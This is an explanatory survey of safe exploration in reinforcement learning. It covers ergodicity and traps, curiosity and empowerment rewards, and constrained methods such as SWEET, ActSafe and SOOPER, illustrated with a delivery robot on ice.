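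Researchers call an environment *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe it as an environment where an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. A maze is ergodic if its corridors run both ways, since a wrong turn only wastes time. A robot helicopter learning to fly is not in an ergodic environment, because it can't recover from a crash on its own. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that almost all exploration methods assume ergodicity. Researchers tend to present this assumption as a harmless technicality, even though most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

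Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, use a delivery robot to show how misleading averages can be when there are traps. Their robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes only 10 steps, but it leads through a crowd, and each trip carries a 1% risk that somebody there will wreck the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, against 80 for the safe one. Over many trips the comparison reverses:

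| Trips planned | Chance of surviving them all on the direct route | Expected points, direct route | Points, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

The figure of 89 is correct only if the robot is still working when the trip begins. The robot can never earn more than 8,910 points in expectation on the direct route, however long the owner plans to use it.

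Baumann and colleagues also describe a condition weaker than full ergodicity that can be enough for learning a good long-run policy. Every state must be *escapable*, meaning that the agent can leave it and reach the states where the best policy spends its time. This is a more realistic standard for the robot on the ice rink, which needs a way back to normal operation after every fall but doesn't need to be able to return to every state it has been in.

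### How exploration theory avoids traps

Liaw and Plaut (2025) find in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory of sequential decision-making assumes an agent can recover from any error. Some theorems assume a limit on how much reward a single choice can lose. Others assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode, as in Jin and colleagues' reward-free algorithm, or that it can reach every state from every other. In each case the agent can ignore risk because it can always make up its losses later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with a formal limit on lost reward essentially work by trying every possible behaviour.

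Theorists can't simply drop the assumption that mistakes are reversible. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Liaw and Plaut take from earlier work, an agent has two actions, one with an unlimited gain and one with an unlimited loss, and no information about which is which. The agent can only guess, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

The option to do nothing helps an agent only when it already knows something about where the danger lies. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can either act or abstain, where abstaining always earns 0 and teaches it nothing. A simplified version of one of their proofs shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 situations, all very unlike anything it knows. Acting either earns 1 point every time or loses about 1,000 points every time, and the agent can't tell which until it acts. If it never acts, it may miss out on 1,000 points, but if it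 acts once to find out, it may lose about as many.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study very thorough explorers in dangerous environments. Their main theorem is about *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the value of its policy converges to the best possible value with probability 1. Values run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on.

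This standard is lower than it sounds because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent stuck in a trap still meets it if no policy could do better from there. The information-seeking agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter published in 2019 also meets it.

The theorem also requires the *No Heaven* assumption that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive it almost all the time.

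The central step is the *Try Everything* lemma. Take any plan that a computer program could carry out, and any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. The agent will carry out the plan from that situation infinitely often. Suppose, for example, that the robot passes a canal every day, and the plan is to drive in. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot goes on passing the canal forever and never drives in.
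2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that driving into the canal brings maximal reward forever after.
3. Because the robot never drives in, it observes the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the best policy has a value of 1 every time the robot passes the canal. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays short of 1, so the gap never closes.
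5. A computer program could simulate the second world, so the agent is supposed to become optimal there. It doesn't, which is a contradiction. The robot must therefore drive in at least once.

The same argument works if the rewards begin after the second plunge, or the hundredth, so no finite number of tries is enough. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans one step at a time.

The theorem follows quickly. Call an event *accessible* if some recognisable situation keeps coming up from which a plan of fixed length would cause the event with a probability of at least ε. If the event stays accessible, the agent will carry out that plan again and again, and the chance that the event hasn't happened after N tries is at most

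(1 − ε)^N

With ε = 1%, the chance that the event has not happened is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. So, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the two outcomes "destroyed" and "incapacitated". They use "incapacitated" because an agent with no means of destroying itself usually can't do much else either. They give the example of a mental hospital, where even a pen can be dangerous. They accept that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. The delivery robot would end up either in a canal or somewhere with no canals, kerbs or traffic, where it couldn't deliver parcels.

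A similar result holds for agents that only become optimal on average over time. Exploring less and less often doesn't help either, because the agent may still never stop. A robot could try a plan once in its first ten days, once in the next hundred, once in the next thousand, and so on forever.

Cohen and colleagues tested three agents with these guarantees in a simulated 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps.

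### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to agents with a very broad guarantee, which no robot on a pavement has. It also gives no time limit, since "with probability 1" means only that the plunge happens eventually. A robot that works for ten years might be taken out of service long before its first plunge.

The proof depends heavily on the breadth of the guarantee. The agent has to consider any world that a program could simulate, including one where the thousandth plunge into a canal brings endless reward. An agent that considers only worlds where water ruins electronics has no reason to test that possibility. A reader commenting on Cohen's online post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* raised a similar objection, that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent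 to choose between giving up knowledge and risking its own destruction. This is plausible, because even a robot that can rule out endless reward in the canal can't rule out that a frozen towpath would save ten minutes on every trip. However, the theorem doesn't show that an agent with this more ordinary uncertainty will inevitably be destroyed.

It also doesn't show that an agent with a weaker guarantee is safe. Cohen and colleagues construct one that leaves its exploration to a mentor, and they prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. An agent could instead simply maximise expected reward given its beliefs. It can decide that a risk isn't worth taking, but how much it explores depends on its *prior*, the beliefs it starts with. Cohen notes in the discussion that almost any policy is the best one under some prior, so a robot with a badly chosen prior could drive into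 the canal on its first day.

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. This is similar to the argument for the ice rink and has the same weakness, because someone has to know in advance which injuries can happen on the rink.

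### Lava, ice and empowerment

A designer could also try to make a curious agent more careful by rewarding it for staying in control. Mantiuk and colleagues' grid with lava and ice tested this. They measured control as *empowerment*, which for a state s is

empowerment(s) = the largest possible value of I(next state; action)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the agent's action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all probability distributions for the agent's actions. In the grid, the agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. On ordinary floor each action leads to a different, predictable state, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a patch of ice sent the agent to a random place, with the same probabilities whichever action it took, empowerment there would be zero.

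The agent starts in a corner room and has to leave through a narrow gap between walls and lava. A larger area lies beyond the gap, and the agent can reach it by a short cut over ice or by a longer, more reliable path. Mantiuk and colleagues ran the simpler agent, which uses a table of transition counts, for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. When rewarded for information gain, the agent visited the most states but also died many times. When rewarded only for empowerment, it never died, because it stayed in its starting state. This is probably because its model initially treated every outcome of an untried action as equally likely, which looks the same as having no control, so only the places it already knew seemed controllable.

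Adding the two rewards together gave more discoveries per death, and the agent still explored most of the grid. Mantiuk and colleagues found a weaker effect in the Dreamer agent, which learned its own description of the grid from images over a million steps. With empowerment alone, it explored the whole of its first room but never got through the gap. The weaker effect may be due to cruder measurements. Dreamer's information-gain reward also responds to random events, and the researchers calculated its empowerment as if it chose actions at random, because finding the best mix of actions would have taken too much computation.

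In this experiment, lava ended the episode and the agent started again with everything it had learned, so it could learn about lava by dying in it. Discoveries per death is a sensible measure for a company that can replace a few lost robots. The number of discoveries before the first death would be more informative when there is only one robot, or when a death means a person's death. The combined reward also made the agent avoid uncontrollable cells only after it had recognised them, but on real ice the first slide may be fatal.

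### Choices that close off knowledge

Some irreversible choices do no harm except to remove a chance to learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play mode keeps the display showing random digits and colours, which depend partly on the buttons the agent presses, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring.

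Inspection is the better choice for learning. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode, and it already knows how the display works, so playing with it teaches nothing. Yet agents that maximise surprisal or empowerment always choose play, as do those that maximise a bonus based on visit counts over 64 steps or more. The display keeps producing surprises, and its response to the buttons gives the agent one bit of empowerment every time the display is active. An agent that maximises discounted information gain chooses inspection. Maximising empowerment kept the grid agent out of the lava, but here it keeps the agent from learning the only important fact available.

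Even a perfect curiosity reward can't make every fact available. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, two bits are unknown, and the agent's first action reveals one and hides the other forever. If the agent chooses by coin toss, it has to guess each bit half the time. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the error is 25% for each bit. Any other way of choosing reduces the error for one bit and raises it for the other. Similarly, a robot's owner can learn a battery's limit by testing it until it fails, but then can't find out how long that battery would have lasted in service.

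### Information as a means

A curiosity reward makes learning an end in itself by rewarding the agent for exploring, even if it never uses what it learns. Alternatively, an agent can explore only when it expects the knowledge to increase its task reward.

Cohen and colleagues work through an example in which an agent has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step, then gives 1 on every press. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button never giving a reward. It spreads the other 1/2 over the possible starting steps, with 1/4 on the first step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1.

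If the agent always presses the first button, it gets a value of 0.5. If it tries the second button once at the start, there is a 1/4 chance that it will earn 1 forever. Otherwise it earns nothing on the first step and 0.5 on each step after that, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The value of trying once is therefore

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore even though it gets no reward for curiosity.

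Now suppose the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The probability that the button will never pay rises to 102/103, leaving 1/103 for all the later steps together. Even if we assume that the button will pay immediately whenever it is ever going to pay, another try is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying. The assumption also makes trying look better than it is, since the chance that the button starts giving reward at step 101 is only about 1 in 10,600.

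An asymptotically optimal agent couldn't stop trying the second button, because the button might start giving reward at step 1,000. The agent in the example accepts this small, known risk. If that happens, the agent will get half the reward it could have got from then on and will never find out. A curiosity reward could also keep the agent trying. If the designer added a fixed bonus of more than 0.5 for each try, the agent would press the second button forever, even when it was almost certain that the button was useless.

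Treating information as a means doesn't make an agent safe, though. Suppose we add a trap to the example, so that the first try also has a 10% chance of destroying the agent and yielding no reward. The value of trying falls to 0.9 × 0.5875, about 0.529, but trying is still the better choice. The agent would accept almost a 15% risk of destruction. It also counts only its own lost reward, so harm to a pedestrian wouldn't affect its choice unless the designer had included that harm in the reward.

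Trained agents can also explore without a curiosity reward. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to choose among three levers, each with a different unknown probability of giving a reward. The model received no other reward. They scaled the scores so that choosing at random scored 0 and knowing the best lever scored 1. When the odds stayed the same for 30 tries on average, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. When the odds changed after every try, so that nothing it learned could be useful later, its score fell to 0.04. The score also fell to about zero when the agent could remember only a short part of its history.

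The agent did less well in a grid with holes and a goal. It closed roughly 55–67% of the gap between random behaviour and the best possible policy, but in some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found it early by luck and stopped exploring. The finished agent explored as a means to reward, but it had learned to do so from data collected by random actions rather than by its own exploration.

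### Whether a deployed agent should keep its curiosity reward

A curiosity reward can make an agent worse at its task after training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, so a reward that persists can pull the policy away from the best one for the task. Some curiosity rewards never fade, particularly in noisy environments. A robot with such a reward might take a longer route past the market square on every delivery.

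Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable agent doesn't need such a reward. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish what curiosity accomplishes from the pleasure people take in it. The useful part is estimating the *value of information*, or how much a new fact would help with whatever the agent is trying to do. If an agent already makes this estimate, they argue, adding a love of discovery is like giving a driver a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. The driver would be no better at buying groceries, and might get stuck opening and closing the door.

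Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the objection that an agent without curiosity would miss knowledge whose value nobody could have foreseen, as when someone digs at an odd patch of soil and finds treasure. They answer that an agent can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It could then always check strange noises but check discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. They allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop exploratory drives of its own. Their main subject is whether a superintelligence would share human feelings, so we should be careful when applying the argument to a delivery robot with a much more limited ability to reason.

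An agent calculates the value of information with the same world model that may be wrong. A robot that is certain it can stop on black ice will calculate that a test is worthless. For the same reason, Sutton's maze agents missed a new shortcut, except for the one that received a bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently. A sufficiently intelligent agent could perhaps work out how often to recheck its beliefs, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Most of today's robots can't, and a simple bonus is an easy substitute.

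But this reply supports only certain kinds of curiosity. A reward based on ensemble disagreement fails in the same way as the calculation, because five models that make the same prediction about black ice produce no reward for testing it. The bonus has to depend on something other than the model's confidence, such as the time since the last test. But such a bonus doesn't take danger into account. An unnecessary test in the maze only wasted a few steps, whereas an agent on a road that periodically rechecks whether hard braking still works on ice will sometimes do so in front of another car.

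So the case for a curiosity reward is strong where the agent can escape every state, but traps make it weak. Engineers can use the reward on the rink and remove it before the robot goes onto the street, but setting its weight to zero may not be enough. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) notes that past bonuses persist in the agent's estimates of how good each action is, so the robot might still favour places that used to earn them. Plan2Explore avoids this by training a separate task policy on the task reward alone.

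Without the reward, the robot can still learn from surprises it doesn't seek out. It can compare each prediction with what its sensors record, slow down when the two differ, and save the data for its owner. If its stopping distances become longer than predicted, the owner can take it back to the rink and test it there.

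## Exploring the real world within safety limits

On the ice rink, the robot has to choose which tests to run, and a bad choice could crack its battery. An agent that never stops trying everything will eventually destroy itself if that is possible. Researchers who study safe exploration therefore set a limit on expected harm and let the agent explore within it. The agent still earns an intrinsic reward for visiting places its model predicts badly, but it may use a policy only if it can show from what it already knows that the policy stays within the limit.

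### Constrained problems and safe sets

In a *constrained decision problem*, every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to

maximise expected total reward, while keeping expected total cost ≤ d

The robot's cost might be 1 each time it hits the rink's barrier, with a limit d of 0.05 per session. While the robot explores, the intrinsic reward replaces the task reward. Because the limit is separate from the reward, no intrinsic reward, however large, can make up for exceeding it. If the designer subtracted the cost from the reward instead, a large enough intrinsic reward could outweigh a crash.

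Safe exploration requires every policy the agent tries while learning to respect the safety limit, whereas many algorithms for constrained problems ensure this only for the final policy.

The *safe set* contains every policy whose expected cost is within the limit. The agent doesn't know exactly which policies these are, because a policy's cost depends on how the world really works. It therefore has to use a smaller set of policies that it can prove safe with its current data. This smaller set starts with a safe baseline policy and grows as the agent learns.

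### A safe set that grows

Suppose the robot has to stop within 1 metre of where it starts braking. Its model includes the rule that stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but not how slippery the ice is. Its sensor measures each stopping distance to within 10 centimetres, and its builders guarantee only that 0.3 metres a second is safe.

If the robot brakes from speed u and measures a distance m, it can predict its stopping distance from any other speed v. The sensor's possible error scales up in the same way, so the robot allows speed v only if

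m(v/u)² + 0.1(v/u)² ≤ 1

The first term is the prediction and the second is a bound on its error. The robot always tests the fastest speed it can prove safe, since that measurement will tell it the most. Suppose the ice has a friction coefficient of 0.1 and the sensor readings happen to be exact:

| Test | Speed tested (m/s) | Measured distance (m) | Fastest speed now proved safe (m/s) | Predicted distance from 2 m/s (m) |
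|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.79 | up to 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 1.4–2.7 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.8–2.3 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.8–2.3 |

By the second test, the robot has calculated that it needs more than a metre to stop from its normal speed of 2 metres a second, although it has never gone faster than 0.79. This corrects the error that would have put it in the road, without any dangerous slides. The calculation depends on stopping distance growing with the square of speed.

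The robot stops raising its speed at about 1.33 metres a second, although it could stop in time from 1.40, because the sensor's error always leaves 10 centimetres in doubt and the robot has to keep that distance in reserve. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this kind of stopping point in general. Exploring a larger safe region provides new data, which improves the model and lets the safe region grow again, until neither can improve further. The paper's algorithm reached such an equilibrium quickly on classic control tasks without breaking a constraint.

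### SWEET

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) presents SWEET, a method for reward-free exploration under a safety limit. In reward-free exploration, an agent first explores without a task and then plans for any reward. The paper scales costs so that the total for one episode is at most 1, and limits the expected total to τ. The agent is given a safe baseline policy with an expected cost of at most τ − κ, so κ is its known safety margin.

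In a world with a small number of states, SWEET works as follows:

1. Run the current exploration policy for one episode. In the first episode, this is the baseline.
2. Estimate every transition probability by counting.
3. For each policy, calculate a bound U on the model's error. The model's estimate of the policy's total reward or cost can't be wrong by more than U, whatever the reward or cost function. The bound is large for policies that lead to rarely visited states.
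4. Decide which policies to admit. If the baseline's predicted cost plus its U is still within κ/2 of the limit or above it, admit only the baseline. Otherwise, admit every policy whose predicted cost plus U is at most τ.
5. Choose the admitted policy with the largest U, and return to step 1.

Exploration ends once the largest U among the admitted policies is small enough. When the agent is given a reward function, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward, again requiring predicted cost plus U to stay within a limit, which can differ from the one used during exploration.

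Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the baseline's cost is at most 0.02. Two other policies each have a predicted cost of 0.01, but U is 0.03 for one and 0.06 for the other. The agent admits the first, because its cost could reach only 0.04, and rejects the second, because its cost could reach 0.07. The agent favors uncertain policies in step 5, but step 4 can exclude them, so it explores unfamiliar places only a little at a time.

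The planning guarantee covers any reward, so the model has to become accurate even for policies that are too dangerous to run. Huang and colleagues prove that it does by considering mixtures of policies. Suppose a reckless policy has an expected cost of 0.80. If the agent used it in one episode out of 26 and the baseline in the rest, the expected cost would be

(1/26) × 0.80 + (25/26) × 0.02 = 0.05

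The mixture is within the limit, and there is always a single policy that visits each state as often as the mixture does. SWEET's bound, U, is concave, meaning its value for a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values for the parts. So if U is small for the mixture, it can't be very large for the reckless policy. The proof also shows that a limit on expected cost allows the agent to act recklessly as long as it does so rarely.

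### How much data safety costs

Without a safety limit, the best known bound on the number of episodes is proportional to HS²A/ε², where H is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the permitted loss of reward. With a limit during exploration only, Huang and colleagues prove that SWEET needs at most on the order of

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Here Δ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. The formula depends on H, S and A exactly as before, and on ε in the same way once ε is small, which is why the title promises "nearly no additional" data.

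Δ and κ, which that description treats as constants, can greatly affect the bound. If the limit is 0.05 and even the safest policy uses up 0.01 of it, then Δ is 0.04 and 1/Δ² is 625. With κ = 0.03 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 700 times as large as it would be without a limit. Because this is an upper bound, the agent may need far less exploration. Still, the result doesn't imply that a robot with a strict limit will learn about as fast as one without any. If the safety limit changes after exploration, another factor of the same kind multiplies the main term.

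The proof requires the agent to see exactly which state it is in, to know how much every action in every state counts toward the safety limit, and to start each episode from the same place. Huang and colleagues also have a version for larger worlds whose transitions follow a limited number of hidden patterns. In this version, the agent must take some random actions to discover the patterns, so it reserves a third of its safety margin for those actions.

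### ActSafe

The ActSafe algorithm (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) doesn't count visits, so it can handle continuous states. Its world model gives a mean prediction μ and an epistemic uncertainty σ. The true outcome should lie within βσ of μ, where β is a safety factor. Every model within this band counts as plausible.

ActSafe treats learning and cost differently. To decide whether a policy is safe, it assumes the plausible model in which the policy costs most, and this worst case must stay within the limit. To choose among the safe policies, it looks for the one that could pass through the most uncertainty, and here it assumes the plausible model in which the policy would do so. The intrinsic reward at each step is

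r = ‖σ(s, a)‖

After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to the task reward and keeps the same limit.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries stays within the safety limit. The agent starts with a *seed* set of safe policies and adds a new one if it is similar enough to a policy already in the set. How similar it must be depends on how sharply the world and the costs can change. After enough episodes, the agent finds a policy close to the best one it can reach this way, but it will miss any better policy that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones. The number of episodes needed grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

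The version for camera images is looser. It uses an ensemble of Dreamer-style world models, takes their disagreement as σ, and replaces the worst plausible cost with

cost + λ × σ

The researchers set λ by hand, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the version of ActSafe closest to the theory incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration. A variant that relied on its mean prediction did incur safety costs, as did OPAX, a curious agent without a safety limit. ActSafe earned somewhat less reward than both.

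The camera version of ActSafe was tested in Safety-Gym, where a simulated robot has to find a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. Training lasted 5 million steps, with a limit of 25 on the total safety cost per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe broke the limit much less than three rival methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. These results exclude a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which the robot didn't have to be safe. The warm-up was 4% of the training, or 200 episodes in which a real robot could break.

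On three harder tasks, where the robot got little reward until it had nearly succeeded, ActSafe did far better than a version without curiosity that pursued only the task reward. ActSafe broke the safety limit only once.

The safety limit may even have helped the agent learn. On a sparse-reward version of the cart task, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX spent time learning about unsafe states, but the rewarding states were inside the safe region. This benefit disappears when the agent needs to know about something outside the safe region.

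In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper from the same group, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) drop the exploration bonus. They sample a finite number of possible models and require each policy to be safe in all of them. They direct exploration by constraining epistemic uncertainty, and report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

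SWEET and ActSafe approve a whole policy before an episode begins. SOOPER, the agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), checks each action instead. It uses a *policy prior*, a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The prior has to be safe, though it may be slow or clumsy.

At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action, and SOOPER calculates

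cost so far + pessimistic future cost of taking the action and then following the prior

If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over. The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for epistemic uncertainty, so the prior takes over earlier where that uncertainty is higher. The agent can therefore visit states that the prior would avoid, as long as it expects that it can return to safety.

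The exploring policy learns from imagined rollouts, with an intrinsic reward for uncertainty on top of the task reward. A rollout ends at the point where the prior would take over in the real world, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely do better. In simulation, the agent used the prior less and less as training went on.

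Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the cost limit. They also bound the total reward the agent loses by not knowing the best safe policy from the start. The bound on lost reward is an advance on ActSafe, which may perform poorly throughout its exploration phase.

The researchers tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and position measurements. Starting from a prior trained in a simulator, it earned roughly twice the prior's reward, and its average safety cost stayed within the limit throughout. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They also trained a prior on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit.

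This is good evidence that an agent can improve its model and its driving on real hardware without exceeding a set cost. The car may still have touched tyres, because the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counted for much less than a crash. In five simulated tasks, the researchers estimated costs by averaging over 128 runs. An accident that happens once in 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

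### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can also leave the risky choices to someone else. Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose as an answer to their impossibility theorem, never explores on its own. It either takes the action it expects to earn the most reward or lets a mentor act, and it learns from what happens.

Mentee keeps a probability distribution over possible worlds and another over possible mentors. It uses both to estimate how much it would learn if the mentor took control for m steps. The chance that it defers at a given step is

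Σ (over m and k) 1/(m²(m+1)) × min(1, (η/m) × G(m, k))

where G(m, k) is the information gain that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring. The constant η sets how readily it defers. For each m, k runs from 0 to m − 1, so the chance of deferring stays up long enough for the mentor to complete an informative sequence of actions. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the total a valid probability.

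Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of Mentee deferring to the mentor falls to zero over time because Mentee, like their 2019 agent, has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. By then it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own earned less.

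Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the 10 × 10 grid where other thorough explorers had fallen into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and the other agents. Few human mentors know where every trap is, but they argue that such mentors can still help because people tend not to attempt complicated and unfamiliar sequences of actions.

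However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. If the mentor never took the robot near a frozen towpath, the robot might predict that the towpath is a quick route, drive onto it and slide into the canal. The guarantee about reward would still hold after the fall, because it compares Mentee with a mentor in the same position.

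In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm must either ask its mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a family simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk approaches zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend this result to agents that also have to earn reward. Their algorithm mostly behaves like an ordinary learner and asks for help in unfamiliar situations, so it wouldn't ask about a danger that looks familiar, such as black ice that looks like wet paving.

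### A known safe start and a known measure of harm

SWEET, ActSafe and SOOPER all require a safe starting policy, and Mentee requires a trustworthy mentor. If the starting policy is unsafe, the agent breaks the safety limit in its first episode, before it has any data that could reveal the mistake.

To prove their theorem about SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues assume that from every state, not just those on its usual route, the prior policy incurs no more safety cost than the best safe policy would. This is demanding because the prior takes over in situations it would never have reached on its own. They also tried a fallback that simply braked, which kept a simulated robot within the safety limit, but the robot learned more slowly. On ice, braking hard may be the most dangerous thing the robot can do, so its engineers would need a fallback that already works there.

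A safe starting policy can also be too cautious. If every speed just above the baseline looks dangerous, the safe set never grows and the model stays wrong. Engineers often obtain the starting policy from a simulator, so it may contain the simulator's mistakes.

The agent also needs to know what counts as harm. The theorems for SWEET, ActSafe and SOOPER take the cost function as given. If the robot's designer penalizes it for hitting the barrier but not for cracking its battery, a hard fall carries no penalty. A curiosity reward may then lead the robot to seek out hard falls, because the robot can't predict them well.

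An agent can learn a cost function from experience, as SOOPER did, but it then needs examples of harm. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes a basic conflict in which the agent must visit possibly unsafe states to build an accurate model, but can avoid all harm only if it already knows which states are unsafe. According to the paper, the cost limit must be high enough for the agent to explore but low enough for the final policy to be safe. Records of other robots' accidents can ease this conflict.

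### When the error bound is wrong

Each safety proof assumes that the truth lies within the agent's error bounds. In the example with the growing safe set, suppose the robot assumes its sensor is accurate to within 1 centimetre, but its first reading is 3 centimetres too short. It measures 1.6 centimetres instead of 4.6 and concludes that 1.86 metres a second is safe. On its second test, at that speed, it slides 1.77 metres and stops 77 centimetres past the line.

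Researchers have found this problem in SafeOpt, an older algorithm that tunes a machine's settings by trying only those it can prove safe. In theory, SafeOpt's error bounds come from an assumption about how smoothly performance varies with the settings, but these bounds are awkward to compute. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), every earlier implementation its authors knew of replaced them with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this rule on 100 randomly generated functions that met the smoothness assumption. Some of the functions went outside the bounds, and running SafeOpt on those functions led to unsafe trials.

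Better formulas help, but someone still has to supply the smoothness limit. As *PACSBO* (2024) explains, too high a limit makes the algorithm overcautious, and too low a limit may make it unsafe. The 2025 paper concludes that nobody can currently ensure safety in practice for algorithms that depend on such a limit. PACSBO estimates the limit from data instead, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that an algorithm that does this is safe under certain assumptions about the unknown function. The proofs for ActSafe and SOOPER also need this kind of smoothness limit.

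For large neural networks, both methods estimate uncertainty from ensemble disagreement. In Cao and Bansal's simulated slippery zone, disagreement was no higher than on ordinary ground. With σ close to zero, ActSafe's penalty λ × σ would also be close to zero, however large λ was. The agent would then have no reason to explore the zone or to avoid it, which is a serious weakness for the safety argument.

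### Average cost and rare catastrophes

A limit on expected cost doesn't limit the worst outcome, even if the agent's model is perfect. One policy might cause 25 light bumps in every episode, each with a cost of 1. Another might have no accidents in 999 out of 1,000 episodes and a crash with a cost of 25,000 in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 25 per episode, so both meet the limit used in Safety-Gym.

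ActSafe and SOOPER assume the worst case when it is uncertain which model is right, but within each model they average over random outcomes. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty and may show that a crash has a probability of exactly one in 1,000. If that probability is within the safety limit, the agent may keep taking the risk.

Small risks also add up, as they did for Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot. If the safety limit allows a 0.001 probability of destruction in each episode, a robot that respects it could still be more likely than not to be destroyed within 1,000 episodes. The theorems don't cover what happens after the robot is destroyed, because they assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode.

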